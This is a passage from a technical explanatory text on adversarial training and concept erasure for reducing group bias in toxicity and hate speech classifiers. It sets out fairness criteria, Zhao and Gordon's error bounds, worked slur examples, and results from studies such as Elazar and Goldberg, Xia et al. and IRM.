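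The last row matters most for group-specific abuse. Beutel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that should detect dangerous content without topic bias. They note that if its adversary trains only on harmless content, the model can still learn topic-specific signs of danger, "such as specific hate slurs". They call this equal opportunity because they count "harmless" as the favourable outcome. In moderation, this approach would protect harmless posts that mention a minority without forcing the encoder to discard information about slurs against that minority. An adversary that trains on all posts without their labels discourages the encoder from keeping information about either the mentions or the slurs.

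Beutel and colleagues tested how the adversary's training data affects fairness, using a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Recall for high or low earners became most equal between men and women when the adversary was trained on that same income group. Training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women made its effect stronger and steadier but reduced accuracy more.

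Han and colleagues tested an adversary that is also given the true class. On the tweets, with the 5 percent limit, it raised accuracy from 68.1 to 70.3 percent and fairness from 92.9 to 95.2. They observe that most researchers in this field justify their work by citing equal opportunity but use a standard adversary, whose objective is demographic parity.

### Reading the representation or only the score

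In all these versions the adversary can read either the whole representation or just the classifier's score. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, argue for the representation, because it gives a guarantee about every classifier later built on it. Suppose one of those classifiers flags 30 percent of posts about A and 10 percent of posts about B. An adversary could copy it, guessing "A" for flagged posts and "B" for the rest. It would be right about 30 percent of the A posts and 90 percent of the B posts. Those percentages add up to 120, while blind guessing gives 100, and the difference of 20 points is the gap in flagging rates. The best possible adversary does at least this well, so if it can't beat blind guessing, no classifier that uses the representation can have a gap.

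The guarantee depends on the best possible adversary, which developers never have. A weak one will make the representation look fairer than it is.

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives the adversary only the classifier's score, plus the true label when the goal is equalized odds. This constraint is looser because the representation can contain the word "women" or a slur, as long as the scores don't reveal the group. When updating the classifier, the method also removes the part of the label gradient that points in the same direction as the adversary's gradient, so that no step towards better predictions helps the adversary.

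They tried to achieve equalized odds between men and women on the same census task. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 percent.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (high earners identified) | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False-alarm rate (others predicted to be high earners) | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The remaining differences between the sexes weren't statistically significant, so the method worked as intended. But it equalized recall by lowering it for men rather than raising it for women, and most of the change in false alarms was an increase for women. If a toxicity classifier reached equal recall this way, it would miss more abuse of the better-protected group and catch no more abuse of the other. Equalized odds doesn't distinguish between lowering one group's recall and raising the other's.

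Zhang and colleagues found the training difficult. Their models at first tended to drift towards demographic parity, even though the adversary had the true labels, and improved only when they gradually increased the adversary's weight. They also proved that the method satisfies the chosen fairness measure under certain conditions, but acknowledged that neural networks usually don't meet those conditions.

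### Taking turns and aiming for a random guess

Gradient reversal updates all the networks at once. The main alternative trains them in turns, holding the adversary fixed while the encoder and classifier learn, then holding those two fixed while the adversary learns. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) describes the two methods as similar in architecture but very different in training.

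Edwards and Storkey alternated between training the encoder and training the adversary, switching after every small batch of data. They explain that the two have to stay roughly matched because the encoder gets weak gradients from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90 percent and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60 percent, which sometimes helped.

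Chen and colleagues alternated between two training steps to hide the target group of a post. In each round, they first trained the adversary to identify the target group. They then froze the adversary and trained the hate speech classifier together with a filter that removes signs of the target group from the representation.

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) wanted to hide from the classifier whether a tweet was in African American English. They adapted a two-phase procedure from *Topics to Avoid* (2019), which used it to stop a classifier from relying on a text's topic. In the first phase, they trained the encoder and classifier normally. In the second, they alternated between training the adversary for two passes through the data and then training the encoder and classifier for two passes, for ten rounds in total.

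They also gave the encoder a different goal. Under gradient reversal, the encoder makes the adversary's loss as large as possible, and it can do this by making the adversary confidently wrong. But a network that is always wrong about two groups still reveals the group, since anyone could reverse its answers. The adversary will learn to do so at its next update, and the two can end up chasing each other. Xia and colleagues instead trained the encoder to bring the adversary's output close to 0.5, a random guess. The encoder and classifier minimize

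α L<sub>label</sub> + (1 − α) L(adversary's output, 0.5),

where the second loss is smallest when the adversary is undecided.

An output of 0.5 means "no information" only if the adversary was trained on equal numbers of tweets from both groups. If one training tweet in ten is in African American English, an adversary that learns nothing from the text should output 0.1. Balancing the adversary's training data, which Beutel and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would remove this mismatch.

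Here a smaller α means more pressure to hide the dialect, the opposite of λ. Xia and colleagues settled on an α of 0.05. Larger values easily led to overfitting and a sharp drop in accuracy on held-out data, and values near zero reduced accuracy even on the training data.

### Huang and Paul's experiment

Huang and Paul used an adversary mainly to make text classifiers more accurate for a varied population of authors, and fairness was a secondary concern. They cite an earlier finding that women are more likely to use the word "weakness" positively and men are more likely to use it negatively. A sentiment classifier that learned only one of these uses would misclassify some authors' text.

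They considered four author factors: gender, age (30 and under, or over 30), country (the United States or elsewhere) and US region (Northeast, Midwest, South or West). The four datasets were tweets about flu vaccination, Amazon music reviews, Yelp hotel reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. None of them concerned toxicity. Reviews with four or five stars counted as positive. The group labels were imperfect, since in a sample of 100 users, human judgements matched the photo-reading software's labels for gender in 88 percent of cases and for age in only 68 percent.

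Their model, NUFA (Neural User Factor Adaptation), uses several LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word while keeping a running memory. All the classifiers share one LSTM, and the document classifier and each demographic classifier also have a private one. Each classifier takes the joined outputs of the shared LSTM and its private LSTM as input. Gradient reversal applies to the demographic classifiers, which discourages the shared LSTM from encoding the author's group.

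Huang and Paul compared NUFA with a version without adversarial training and with DANN, Ganin and colleagues' original model, which has no private components. They also tested three models that did not use demographics: a simple word-sequence classifier, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short patterns of words, and a bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM), which processes the text in both directions. The table shows the results for gender. The scores are weighted F1 multiplied by 100, where weighted F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by how common each class is.

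| Model | Flu tweets | Music | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences, no adaptation | 86.6 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| CNN, no adaptation | 87.9 | 77.6 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| Bi-LSTM, no adaptation | 86.9 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.5 |
| DANN | 86.4 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| NUFA without adversarial training | 87.4 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| NUFA | 88.6 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 |

NUFA beat the Bi-LSTM on every dataset, but adversarial training accounts for only part of the improvement. On the music reviews, NUFA's advantage was 6.8 points, and 6.6 of those remained without adversarial training. Across all four factors and four datasets, the effect of removing adversarial training ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 1.6. The score fell in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and the average change over all 16 was a drop of 0.5 points. The direction is fairly consistent, but Huang and Paul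 report one score per model with no measure of variation between runs, so a difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

When adapting for gender, DANN did worse than the Bi-LSTM on three of the four datasets, by 0.5 points on tweets, 2.9 on hotels and 2.0 on restaurants. It also did worse on the same three datasets for age and country, and on two of them for region, but on music reviews it did about 5 points better for every factor. The two models may differ in more than the adversary, so the losses may not come only from hiding the group. Still, they show that a model built for invariance doesn't necessarily classify better across a varied population.

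Adapting to all four factors at once helped slightly, but only when Huang and Paul gave more weight to the factors that were easier to predict from the text. This version scored 90.1 on the tweets, compared with 89.6 for country, the best single factor. All these scores cover the whole test set, so they can't show whether errors became more equal between men and women or between regions.

Gupta and colleagues contrast Huang and Paul's model with their own, and the contrast fits Huang and Paul's stated goal of a single representation that doesn't change with demographics. But Huang and Paul also write that their design "helps the text classifier capture demographic knowledge". The architecture allows for this because no adversary receives the output of the document classifier's private LSTM. Training discourages that LSTM from learning how a particular group writes only indirectly, through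 the word embeddings (the numerical word codes that all the LSTMs share).

NUFA therefore combines shared and private parts, as does the model that Gupta and colleagues built. Their model has a private branch for each group, while NUFA has one private LSTM, which predicts gender, and one document classifier for all authors.

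## When hiding the group costs accuracy and when it does not

Hiding the group can reduce accuracy because some loss is mathematically unavoidable, or because training reaches a poor solution when a better one exists. Zhao and Gordon derived a minimum for the unavoidable loss. This minimum depends only on the difference between the groups' base rates and is zero when those rates are equal.

### A minimum number of errors

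The theorem applies to any classifier that satisfies demographic parity (equal flagging rates). Let *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> be the base rates, and let *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub> be the shares of each group's posts that the classifier gets wrong, counting both misses and false alarms. Then

*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> ≥ |*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>|.

The proof has three steps.

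1. Let *q* be the share of posts that the classifier flags in each group. If 5 percent of a group's posts are toxic and the classifier flags 10 percent, at least 5 percent of the posts must be false alarms. If it flags too few, the shortfall consists of misses. Either way, the error rate is at least the distance between *q* and the base rate.
2. So *e*<sub>A</sub> ≥ |*b*<sub>A</sub> − *q*| and *e*<sub>B</sub> ≥ |*q* − *b*<sub>B</sub>|.
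3. Going from *b*<sub>A</sub> to *q* and then from *q* to *b*<sub>B</sub> can't be shorter than going straight from *b*<sub>A</sub> to *b*<sub>B</sub>. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives the theorem.

So at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a larger model or a better training method can't lower this bound. The bound also applies to any classifier built on a group-invariant representation, because such a classifier flags both groups equally often.

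Real classifiers can make far more errors than this minimum. In the invented example, 20 percent of posts about one group and 10 percent of posts about the other were toxic. The classifier flagged 16 percent of each group's posts and misclassified 12 percent of each group's posts. Its two error rates add up to 24 percentage points, but demographic parity requires only 10.

If the flagging rates differ by *d*, the minimum falls to |*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>| − *d*, so developers can recover some accuracy by accepting a small difference. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) does this for models that predict a number. It lets the groups' predictions differ by up to a chosen tolerance because exact parity can be too restrictive.

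Zhao and Gordon tested the theorem on the census task of predicting high earners, using an adversary to hide gender. In the data, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women were high earners, a base-rate gap of 19.7 points. The last column shows their formula applied to each result.

| Adversary's weight | Error rates, men plus women | Gap in share predicted to be high earners | Minimum for the summed error rates |
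|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

With a weight of up to 5, the adversary closed most of the gap and added only 2 points to the summed error rates. The theorem's minimum for that sum rose by almost 16 points, but the model already made so many errors that its sum stayed well above the minimum. Raising the weight to 50 added another 6.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The minimum barely moved in that step, so the theorem doesn't explain the added error, which came from giving the adversary too much weight in training.

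### A slur used against one group

Equal base rates reduce the minimum to zero, but a model can still lose accuracy if it hides the group in the wrong way. Suppose there are 1,000 posts about group A and 1,000 about group B, and 100 posts about each group are toxic. All the toxic posts about A contain a common insult, as do 40 of those about B. The other 60 toxic posts about B are recognizable only by a slur used against B. No harmless post contains an insult or the slur.

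Training against the adversary could make the encoder drop the slur from its representation. The classifier would then catch all 100 toxic posts about A but only 40 of the 100 about B, a recall of 100 percent for A and 40 percent for B.

Dropping the slur would hide the group only partly, because common insults would still appear in 10 percent of posts about A and 4 percent of posts about B. If the encoder passes on only the insults and the slur, the best possible adversary has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.666. Without the slur, the loss is 0.686, compared with 0.693 for blind guessing. Dropping the slur therefore closes about three quarters of the gap between the adversary's loss and that of blind guessing, which is enough for training to reward it.

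Alternatively, the encoder could merge the slur and the common insults into a single feature, "contains a demeaning term", and discard everything else. This feature appears in 10 percent of posts in each group, so no adversary can use it to predict the group better than chance, and the representation is fully group-invariant. The slur still triggers the feature, and the classifier catches all 200 toxic posts with no false alarms.

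This is possible because invariance restricts only the encoder's output. Internally, the encoder can still detect the slur and take the target group into account. It could also combine "oven" with a mention of Jews and output a general "threat" feature, while treating "oven" in a recipe as harmless.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a positive result, which limits how far the two groups' error rates can differ:

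|*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>| ≤ *n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub> + *D* + *R*.

Here *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the error rates each group would have under its own best possible decision rule. *D* measures how different the groups' representations are. It equals the best adversary's accuracy on A plus its accuracy on B, minus 100 percent, which is the total for blind guessing. *R* is the share of posts on which the two groups' best rules disagree, measured in whichever group has the smaller share. If the best rules rarely disagree and the labels are predictable, hiding the group forces the two groups' error rates together by reducing *D*.

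With the merged feature, all four terms are zero. The best rule for both groups flags any post with a demeaning term and makes no errors in either group. When the encoder drops the slur, *n*<sub>B</sub> is 6 percent and *D* is 6 points, so the limit is 12 points. The actual difference is 6 points.

The theorem limits only the difference between the groups, so detection could still be equally poor in both. In the census experiment, even the difference hardly changed, from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 at the highest weight. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to noise in the data and to different best rules for men and women.

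### When one group receives more abuse

If group A instead has 50 toxic posts and group B has 150, their base rates are 5 and 15 percent. Even if the merged feature still identifies every toxic post, demographic parity then requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 10 percentage points. The table shows three ways to satisfy parity, assuming that the classifier flags toxic posts before harmless ones.

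| Share flagged in each group | Harmless posts about A flagged | Toxic posts about B missed | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 100 | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 15% | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

Every row meets the minimum exactly, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another, but the harm differs. Flagging 5 percent leaves two thirds of the abuse of B online, while flagging 15 percent removes 100 harmless posts about A.

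Ordinary training favours one flagging rate over another if the groups differ in size. Suppose nine posts in ten are about A. Flagging 5 percent of each group's posts would then give an overall error rate of 1 percent, compared with 9 percent for flagging 15 percent. A model trained to minimize overall error under demographic parity would therefore flag 5 percent and miss most of the abuse of B. As Zhao and Gordon point out, overall error can be small even when a minority group has a high error rate.

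### Giving the adversary the true label

An adversary that also receives each post's true label avoids this penalty. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses two adversaries, one for each true label. In a toxicity classifier, one would learn to distinguish toxic posts about group A from toxic posts about group B, and the other would do the same for harmless posts.

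In the example with 50 and 150 toxic posts, every toxic post has the merged feature and no harmless post does. Neither adversary can learn anything about the group from this feature, so training doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping it. The classifier can then flag exactly the 50 toxic posts about A and the 150 about B.

If toxic posts have the same distribution of representations in both groups, any classifier built on those representations catches the same share *r* of toxic posts in each group. If the same holds for harmless posts, the classifier also has the same false-alarm rate *f* in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds. Its flagging rates then differ by the base-rate gap times (*r* − *f*). For a perfect classifier, *r* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the flagging rates differ by exactly the base-rate gap and the minimum from Zhao and Gordon's theorem falls to zero.

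Zhao and colleagues also prove that the two groups' error rates then total no more than 2(1 − *r* + *f*). Each group's error rate is a weighted average of the miss rate, 1 − *r*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, so it can't exceed their sum. Reducing misses and false alarms overall therefore limits the errors in both groups.

Equalized odds does not, however, make the two groups' overall error rates equal. They differ by the base-rate gap times the difference between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. With base rates of 20 and 10 percent, a miss rate of 40 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the error rates differ by 0.10 × 0.35, or 3.5 percentage points.

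An adversary that sees the true label still penalizes an encoder for keeping a slur as a separate feature, but it doesn't reward the encoder for dropping the slur. In the version with 100 toxic posts in each group, all the toxic posts with the slur are about B. If the encoder drops the slur, these become the only toxic posts with no visible insult, so the adversary can still identify the same 60 posts. Its best possible loss is 0.419 whether the encoder keeps the slur separate or drops it, and rises to 0.693 only if the encoder merges the slur with the other insults.

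In practice, using the true label has not stopped invariance from reducing accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on the census data and on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. They also weighted the classifier's training so that each true label counted equally. On COMPAS, where 47 percent of defendants reoffended, every tested method for hiding the group lost accuracy as the adversary's weight grew, and theirs lost the least. On the census data, where only a quarter of people were high earners, theirs was the only method that equalized error rates between men and women, but it made more errors in total.

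Zhao and colleagues blame the equal weighting for much of the loss in accuracy, because it gives the rarer label extra influence. Toxic posts are even rarer than that label, so the same weighting would probably cause more false alarms in moderation. Developers can keep the two adversaries and leave out the weighting, which Zhao and colleagues also tried.

Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of adversary on the tweets and on short biographies. For the biographies, the classifier predicted one of 28 professions, while the adversary was trained to recover gender and economic status. Without an adversary, accuracy on the biographies was 81.5 percent and the fairness score was 55.5. When they allowed a loss of up to 5 percent of accuracy on the development set, accuracy was 77.2 percent and fairness 62.0 with a standard adversary, and 77.6 percent and 63.7 with one given the true label.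 The differences between the two adversaries are smaller than the variation between runs. The label helped more clearly on the tweets, but the model without an adversary was again more accurate.

### Base rates in toxicity data

The minimum error that demographic parity requires is small for the data that Gupta and colleagues used to test their separate branches for men and women. The test set has 7,554 posts about only men, of which 1,282 (about 17.0 percent) are toxic, and 9,972 about only women, of which 1,430 (about 14.3 percent) are toxic. Under demographic parity, the error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least 2.6 percentage points. A classifier that was otherwise perfect would make about 26 errors in total on 1,000 posts about men and 1,000 about women.

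The models that Gupta and colleagues compared misclassified roughly 14 percent of posts about men and 13 percent of posts about women, which adds up to about 27 points. These figures include posts about both genders, but the comparison is still clear. If hiding gender made such a classifier much worse, the difference in base rates would not be enough to explain it.

Other pairs of groups differ more. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduces the full collection of comments that this data comes from and reports the share of toxic comments for several identities.

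| Identity mentioned | Comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% |

If a model flags comments that mention women and comments that mention gay people at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 14.7 percentage points. Even the best such model would therefore have an error rate above 7 percent on at least one group.

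These errors are measured against the annotators' labels. If annotators are too quick to call a comment toxic when it mentions gay people, part of the gap in base rates comes from mislabelling, and some of the "errors" needed for parity would be correct decisions. Borkan and colleagues also used earlier models to select some of the comments for identity labelling, so the comments are not a random sample.

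Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, deliberately made the gap much larger. They drew comments from the same collection so that half were toxic and half were about a chosen group, such as Black people. In one training set, 80 percent of comments about the group were toxic, compared with 20 percent of the others. In the second, the figures were 90 and 10 percent. They reversed the pattern in the test set, where 10 percent of comments about the group were toxic, compared with 90 percent of the others.

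They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which doesn't use an adversary. IRM trains a model to use features that predict the label in the same way in every training set. This discourages the model from relying on the group if the group's link to toxicity varies between those sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Group | Same pattern, ordinary | Same pattern, IRM | Reversed pattern, ordinary | Reversed pattern, IRM |
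|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

For three of the four groups, IRM was less accurate on comments like those in training and more accurate when the pattern changed. So whether relying less on the group lowers accuracy depends partly on the test data. If a model is trained on a forum where most comments about Black people are racist, relying less on the group could make it more accurate elsewhere.

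The theorem explains much of IRM's modest accuracy on the reversed comments. For Black people, IRM flagged the two halves of the test set at rates only 2.4 points apart, while the base rates differed by 80 points. Its error rates on the two halves therefore had to add up to at least 77.6 points. Because the halves were equal in size, its accuracy could not exceed 61.2 percent, and it reached 58.1 percent. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model fully independent of the misleading pattern could reach 80 percent, but such a model would have to flag the two halves at rates at least 40 points apart, so demographic parity is the wrong target when base rates are this unequal.

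### Solutions that training may not find

The merged feature in the slur example shows that an accurate invariant representation can exist, but a model may not learn it. Adragna and colleagues found that IRM had learned to use comment length as its invariant feature. Length may be a fairer guide to toxicity than a mention of Black people, but it has little to do with what makes a comment abusive.

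*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models that face data unlike their training data, also includes Civil Comments. The researchers tested CORAL, a method that penalizes differences between groups in the average and spread of their representations. They split the comments by identity mentioned and by true label. Accuracy on the worst subset rose from 56.0 percent with ordinary training to 65.6 percent with CORAL. The researchers credit the increase to their training procedure, which showed the model more examples from small subsets, so the result is not evidence that invariance itself helped. A method that focused on the worst subset, without requiring invariance, reached 70.0 percent.

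Concept erasure removes one kind of information from an existing representation. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), a method can erase the group and lose nothing else if the groups' distributions match after relabelling. Suppose posts about group A fall into two equally common types, and so do posts about group B. The method can give the first type in both groups one code and the second type in both groups another, so that the codes reveal the type but not the group.

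If the distributions don't match, hiding the group also removes other information. In the slur example, toxic posts about A contain one kind of demeaning term and those about B contain two, so merging them loses the distinction between the slur and a common insult, which a toxicity classifier doesn't need. But an erasure that loses no other information could still ruin a toxicity classifier. The method ignores toxicity labels when it pairs up types, so it could give a slur against B the same code as an equally common harmless word in posts about A.

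The researchers tested their method by erasing religion from an OpenAI embedding model's representations of online comments. Toxicity scores then depended much less on religion, and the prediction error rose only slightly. This suggests that hiding a target group can have little effect on accuracy when the representation comes from a large, well-trained model. However, the average error could stay small even if the representations lost information about a slur that appears in very few comments.

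*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports less encouraging results for strong erasure. Its method removes a chosen number of dimensions from the representation. Removing a few makes the hidden attribute much harder to recover, but strong erasure often requires removing many, which can make the representation less useful. Past a certain point, removing more dimensions hides little more of the attribute and significantly damages the representation, much as the highest adversary weight did in the census experiment.

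Rare slurs are the hardest case for all these methods. An encoder has to learn that a slur is an insult before it can merge it with common insults. If the slur appears in only a handful of training posts, the label classifier provides little signal to distinguish it from an unusual surname or place name. Concept erasure has a related problem because it requires an estimate of how each group's posts are distributed, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* acknowledges that this may be difficult with little data. More labelled examples could help with both problems, as could an encoder that has already learned the word in general training. Neither would reduce the errors that demographic parity requires when base rates differ.

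## Adversarial training tested on hate speech

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) found that representations can still contain information about the author's group after the adversary's accuracy has fallen to chance. A new classifier trained on those representations predicted the group better than chance.

### What a fresh classifier can recover

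They trained one model to predict whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, and another to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user, after deleting the emojis and user names. Neither task involved hate speech. They trained the adversary to identify the author's race, gender or age. Software assigned the race labels based on the author's location and wording, so "race" here means African American English or standard American English. Half the tweets came from each group, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

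After training, Elazar and Goldberg kept the encoder fixed and trained a new classifier on its output, using the same tweets and the same design as the adversary. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and hidden attribute | Group recovered, no adversary | Group recovered, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
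| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The adversary's own accuracy was about 50 percent in every row. Adversarial training had removed more than half of the recoverable information about race from the sentiment model, but very little of the information about gender. The fresh classifier was even more accurate on tweets that neither network had seen, correctly predicting race from the sentiment model 59.7 percent of the time.

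Accuracy a few points above chance can matter. Madras and colleagues' argument implies that with 56 percent accuracy on a balanced set of tweets, a later classifier could flag the two groups at rates 12 points apart, and with 63.1 percent, 26 points apart. The sentiment and mention models may not use the leftover information this way, but nothing in the representation prevents it.

Elazar and Goldberg found the gap between the two classifiers surprising. A likely reason is that the adversary learns from a representation that keeps changing, while the fresh classifier learns from a fixed one. They tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment model to 54.8 percent, but with ten the model could not learn its main task. No setting worked best everywhere, and none removed all information about the group.

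Skewed data made the problem worse. When one group wrote 80 percent of the tweets with one sentiment and the other group wrote 80 percent of those with the other, a new classifier still identified the writer's race 60.6 percent of the time after adversarial training. Using five adversaries lowered this only to 58.6 percent. Toxicity datasets often have a similar skew, because toxic labels are more common for some groups than for others.

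The leftover information came partly from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten fresh classifiers and looked at the tweets that at least nine of them identified correctly. These tweets contained significantly rarer words than the tweets on which the classifiers split evenly. A rare word that only one group uses may appear too few times for the adversary to weaken it.

A slur against a small minority could survive adversarial training for the same reason, but that would help detection only if the classifier had learned that the word was an insult.

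The finding also affects how to read earlier results from Li, Baldwin and Cohn, who tried to hide the gender, age and location of Trustpilot reviewers. They reported only their adversaries' accuracy, and a fresh classifier might have recovered more of this information.

### Better adversaries and stricter tests

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, tried to close this gap with a method called Adversarial Scrubber. It places a small network, the scrubber, between a BERT encoder and the two classifiers. They trained the scrubber to make the adversary assign similar probabilities to the groups, then tested the scrubber's output with a new classifier.

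On the tweets with gender labels, the fresh classifier's accuracy fell from 18.5 points above chance to 0.8, and on those with age labels it fell from 10.1 to 4.7. Accuracy at predicting mentions barely changed. Race was harder to hide than gender or age. In the sentiment model, the fresh classifier's accuracy at predicting race fell from 31.2 points above chance to 8.2, and sentiment accuracy dropped from 76.4 to 72.9 percent. The scrubber removed more information about race than Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries had, but BERT had also encoded much more of it than their LSTM.

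Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that their method leaks no information about the group under certain conditions. One condition is that the adversary always predicts the group as well as possible, but Elazar and Goldberg had found that adversaries fall short of this in practice. They mention hate speech detection as a possible use of the method, but none of the eight datasets in Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' paper involved it.

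Two of these researchers, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), later stopped using an adversary. In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, they trained the encoder to make the representations of texts from the same group uncorrelated with one another. They reported significantly less leakage to a nonlinear classifier, which can pick up complicated patterns.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, retested both methods and several others. They trained various nonlinear classifiers to recover the group and reported the accuracy of the best one. With BERT fine-tuned on the main task, even the best of the older methods left the group recoverable with accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance. For race in the sentiment task, the figure was 13 points, compared with the 8.2 originally reported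 for Adversarial Scrubber. The stricter test probably explains much of the difference. Whether a model appears to have "removed" a group therefore depends heavily on which classifiers are used to try to recover it.

### False alarms for African American English

Hate speech researchers have mostly used adversarial training to reduce false positives for African American English. Annotators often label harmless tweets in this dialect as abusive, and classifiers learn to do the same. Xia and colleagues tried to prevent this by training an LSTM classifier to remove signs of the dialect from its internal representation of each tweet.

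The researchers knew of no dataset with labels for both toxicity and dialect, so they combined several sources. The toxicity labels came from two public collections of tweets. The 2017 collection has 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or neither, and the 2018 collection has 100,000 labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers used software to label dialect. For a further test, they took 20,000 tweets associated with African American users and assumed that all were harmless. As a rough check, they searched for 20 words from a hate speech lexicon and found them in about 2 percent of these tweets, compared with about 20 percent of the tweets in the toxicity datasets.

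The table shows how often the models wrongly flagged tweets in African American English, in percent. "Offensive" includes the label "abusive" in the 2018 collection.

| Training data | Test tweets | Called offensive, before | After | Called hateful, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 collection | Same collection | 20.9 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 2018 collection | African American users | 16.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
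| 2017 collection | Same collection | 38.3 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 2017 collection | African American users | 23.7 | 24.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Adversarial training helped a little on the 2018 collection. The share of harmless tweets in the dialect that the model flagged as abusive fell by about three percentage points, to nearly 18 percent. For example, the model no longer flagged a tweet by someone who was hungry and needed a shower. Overall accuracy fell from 81.2 to 80.3 percent, and F1 rose slightly.

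With the 2017 collection, false alarms on test tweets in African American English rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent. Xia and colleagues point out that 97 percent of these tweets had toxic labels, which left only 49 on which the model could improve. The rise amounts to about two tweets. But the small sample can't explain why false alarms also rose slightly on the 20,000 tweets by African American users. If toxic labels were as common in the training tweets in the dialect, the model had very few harmless ones to learn from, and hiding the dialect could not add more.

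The paper shows that the model trained on the 2018 collection flagged fewer harmless tweets in African American English. It doesn't report false alarms for tweets in other dialects, so it doesn't show whether the model treated the dialects more equally.

With longer training, the adversary's accuracy gradually fell by 2 to 10 points, depending on the collection. But the hate speech classifier's accuracy dropped sharply after six epochs (passes through the data) on the 2017 collection and eight on the 2018 collection. Xia and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to remove the dialect completely without making detection worse.

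In the 2018 test set, 71 percent of the tweets in African American English were labeled toxic, a much higher share than for other tweets. By Zhao and Gordon's theorem, hiding the dialect completely therefore makes some errors against these labels unavoidable. But if many of the labels are wrong, some of the predictions counted as errors are correct.

A sudden collapse also looks like a training failure. Hiding the dialect had 95 percent of the weight in the loss, and Elazar and Goldberg's models stopped learning their main task when the adversary's weight was too high. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Xia and colleagues also relied on the adversary's own accuracy to judge how well the dialect was hidden, so nobody knows how much of it a newly trained classifier could have recovered. They didn't measure recall on slurs or on attacks against any particular group.

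### Matching the labels across dialects

*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, which Diana Iftimie and Erik Zinn wrote in 2020 and posted in 2025, repeated the experiment with a stronger encoder. They compared Xia and colleagues' alternating method with gradient reversal, using two training sets from the 2018 collection. Each set had equal numbers of tweets in African American English and in what the dialect software calls White-aligned English. One set roughly kept each dialect's original mix of labels, so more of the African American English tweets were labeled abusive. The other set had the same mix of labels for both dialects.

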